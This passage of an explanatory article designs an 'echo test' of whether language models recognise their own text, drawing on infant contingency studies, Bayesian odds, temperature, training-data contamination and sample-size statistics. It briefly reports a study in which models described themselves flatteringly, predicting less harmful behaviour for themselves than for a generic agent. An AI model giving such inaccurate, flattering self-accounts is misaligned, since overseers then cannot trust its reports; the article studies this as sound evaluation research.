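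In the simplest case, the live stream repeats one word from the model's message. The model can then compare what it sees with what each explanation predicts:

new odds = old odds × P(match if the stream follows the model) / P(match if it doesn't)

Suppose a stream that follows the model always matches, and an unrelated stream matches by chance one time in ten. Each match then makes the odds that the stream follows the model 10 times higher (1/0.1). If the odds start out even, three matches in a row raise them to 1,000 to 1.

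The chance of an accidental match depends on what the model writes. If it writes "basil" on every turn and the recording also contains nothing but "basil", both streams always match and the odds never change. If it picks words that would appear in the recording only once in a thousand times, a single match gives odds of 1,000 to 1. Toddlers who suddenly change how they shake a toy also make a coincidence less likely.

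Real users make mistakes. If the live stream matches only 90% of the time, each match multiplies the odds by 9 and each miss divides them by 9. Three matches then give odds of 729 to 1, and a miss after that lowers them to 81 to 1.

A model could pass this version by matching strings, so the experimenter also needs streams that depend on the model without repeating it:

| | Depends on what the model writes | Recorded in another conversation |
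|---|---|---|
| Repeats words | A live echo | An old echo |
| Doesn't repeat words | "Red" after a question, "blue" after a statement | An old series of reds and blues |

With only two colours, an unrelated stream fits the rule half of the time. Even a model that has been told the rule needs ten fitting replies to reach odds of 1,024 to 1. If the model has to consider 50 equally likely rules, one or two of them will probably fit a recording for the first five turns by luck. The odds in favour of any one rule pass 1,000 to 1 only after 16 fitting replies, so 20 turns would be barely enough.

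Halfway through some of the games, the experimenter should swap the two streams without warning. A model that has detected the dependence should then change its answer, while one that prefers the letter A should not. Nadel and colleagues used a similar switch with two-month-olds to rule out tiredness.

The experiment should measure the model's anticipation as well as its final choice. *Sensorimotor Contingencies as a Key Drive of Development* (Jacquey, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2019) reviews experiments in which infants of six and eight months learned that a picture would appear when they moved their eyes, and began to anticipate it. With a language model, the experimenter can measure anticipation directly from the probability the model gives to the next colour. If reds and blues are equally common, a model that hasn't found the rule should have an average surprise of about 0.69 nats at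 each colour. This should fall towards zero as the model learns from the live stream, but not when it is given the recording.

The model's own messages are also informative. Jacquey and colleagues describe experiments by Watanabe and Taga in which moving one arm set off a mobile. Two-month-olds moved all four limbs more, three-month-olds moved both arms more, and four-month-olds moved only the connected arm more. This sequence is uncertain in infants because later work did not find it, but it suggests looking for a similar narrowing in a model, which might first vary the length, topic and form of its messages together and then switch only between questions and statements. If the model does this more when one stream is live than when both are recordings, it is probably testing the streams and not just varying its messages out of habit.

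### Has the model read about the test?

Unlike infants, language models have probably been trained on many descriptions of the mirror test, and newer models may also have been trained on the echo test posted in 2025. Mitchell describes two ways this can inflate a score. The training data may contain the exact test, or it may contain similar questions that let the model work out an answer without having the more general ability.

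Developmental psychologists use unfamiliar objects to control for what a child has already experienced. *Comparing Machines and Children* (2023), an early attempt to give developmental experiments to a language model, recommends the same approach. Mitchell and Martha Lewis did something similar with letter-string puzzles, changing the order of the alphabet or replacing its letters with symbols. People did about as well on the altered puzzles as on the originals, while the GPT models tested did substantially worse.

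In an echo test, the user could send back the model's sentences in reverse order, or replace the name of every plant with the name of a tool. A model that has only learned to say "that's what I just said" should do well on exact copies and much worse on these altered ones. But altered copies are also harder to match with the original, so the experimenter should alter repetitions of the user's own earlier messages in the same way and see whether the model's performance drops as much. Some of the alterations should stay unpublished until the test is over.

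### Wording and temperature

Small changes in a question can change a model's answer. *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests* (Science News) describes a study of 11 language models in which reordering multiple-choice options could affect performance. The experimenter should therefore ask the authorship question in several ways and swap the order of "yes" and "no". Hao and Ho's results suggest that the question also has to specify what "you" refers to.

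The software's temperature setting also matters. It controls how often the software picks less likely words:

new probability of a word ∝ (original probability)^(1/T)

T is the temperature, and the new probabilities have to add up to 1. In the earlier basil example, the model gave "dry" a probability of 0.90 and two other words 0.05 each. At a temperature of 2, the probability of "dry" falls to 0.68, and at 0.5 it rises to 0.99. At zero, the software always picks the most likely word.

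*AwarenessBench* used a temperature of 0.7 for models without reasoning, to reflect typical use, and zero for some tests of knowledge, to get more stable results. Generating the texts here at a temperature of zero would be a bad choice because it would make accidental matches with a recording more likely. For the final yes or no, the experimenter can avoid choosing a temperature by reading the probabilities of the two answers directly, if the company makes them available.

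### What models say about themselves

Experimenters have good reason to test a model rather than ask it whether it would recognise its own words, because models can be poor at predicting their own behaviour. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to predict how they would behave in nine evaluations, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer under pressure. The correlation between predicted and actual behaviour was 0.04 when the models had only a description of the situation, and 0.24 when they saw the exact questions.

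The models' answers predicted their behaviour just as well when the question was about "capable AI agents in general", with a correlation of 0.28. Other models' answers about themselves were better predictors of a model's behaviour, with a correlation of 0.35. Most of the useful information was therefore about AI assistants in general. The models also described themselves flatteringly, predicting less harmful behaviour for themselves than for a generic agent.

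"Did you generate this text?" also asks for a self-report, but the experimenter can check the answer against the truth. Blandfort and Pawar's control would strengthen the test. The experimenter shows the complete conversation to a second model and asks whether the assistant in it generated the text. If the second model scores the same d′, any reader could have worked out the answer from the conversation. The texts should also be harmless and equally good, because a model may deny generating bad advice only because an assistant shouldn't give it.

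People could take the same test. *Philosophy of Cognitive Science in the Age of Deep Learning* (2024) suggests that principles from comparative and developmental psychology can reduce bias when researchers compare humans and machines. For a fair comparison, volunteers would write some of the messages and later judge them from the same transcripts. They would still remember writing the messages, so the experimenter should also test volunteers who only read the transcripts.

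### How many conversations?

The echo test used an average of four conversations per model, far too few to estimate d′. An approximate formula for its uncertainty is:

variance of d′ ≈ H(1 − H) / (n × φ(z(H))²) + F(1 − F) / (n × φ(z(F))²)

H is the hit rate, F is the false-alarm rate, n is the number of texts of each kind, and φ is the height of the bell curve at that point. For the model with 80% hits and 30% false alarms, 20 texts of each kind give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5 to 2.2. With 200 of each kind, the interval narrows to between 1.1 and 1.6.

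These figures assume that the conversations are independent. If 200 conversations come from ten requests used 20 times each, answers to the same request will tend to be alike. If the correlation between those answers is 0.2, the 200 conversations carry as much information as 200 / (1 + 19 × 0.2), or about 42, independent ones. Using 200 different requests once each is therefore better than using ten requests 20 times each. Very short contingency tests are also unreliable. Stoytchev's two proportions swung widely for the first five minutes, when a single noisy movement could change 1/2 to 1/3.

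An experimenter with this many choices of wording, temperature and text could easily keep trying until something worked. Researchers can prevent this by preregistering a study, which means publishing their predictions and methods before they collect the data. Blandfort and Pawar did something close to this. They used one part of the data to choose their prompts and settings, wrote down their claims, and then opened the other part, which they used only once.

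The plan for the proposed test should state the expected answers in all eight versions, the number of conversations and the rule for excluding unusable replies. It should also fix any pass mark, because part of the role-swap experiment's main finding depended on where the researchers set theirs.

*The potential -- and the pitfalls -- of using pre-trained language models* (2025) recommends testing each developmental phenomenon with several experiments, so one experiment would not be enough here. A model that scores well on authorship in the eight conversations should also use that information when nobody asks who wrote what. For example, it should correct only its own earlier mistakes when the instructions tell it to.

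Other groups should then look for other explanations of the result. Mitchell describes how this happened with a 2007 study in which infants watched a wooden circle with googly eyes struggle up a hill. One shape helped it up and another pushed it down, and nearly all the infants later reached for the helper. In 2012, Scarf and colleagues noticed that the circle bounced at the top of the hill only when it was helped. When they made it bounce after being hindered too, the infants chose the two shapes equally often. The 2007 study's first author replied in 2015 that the new version might have hidden the circle's goal from the infants. In 2024, a much larger replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.
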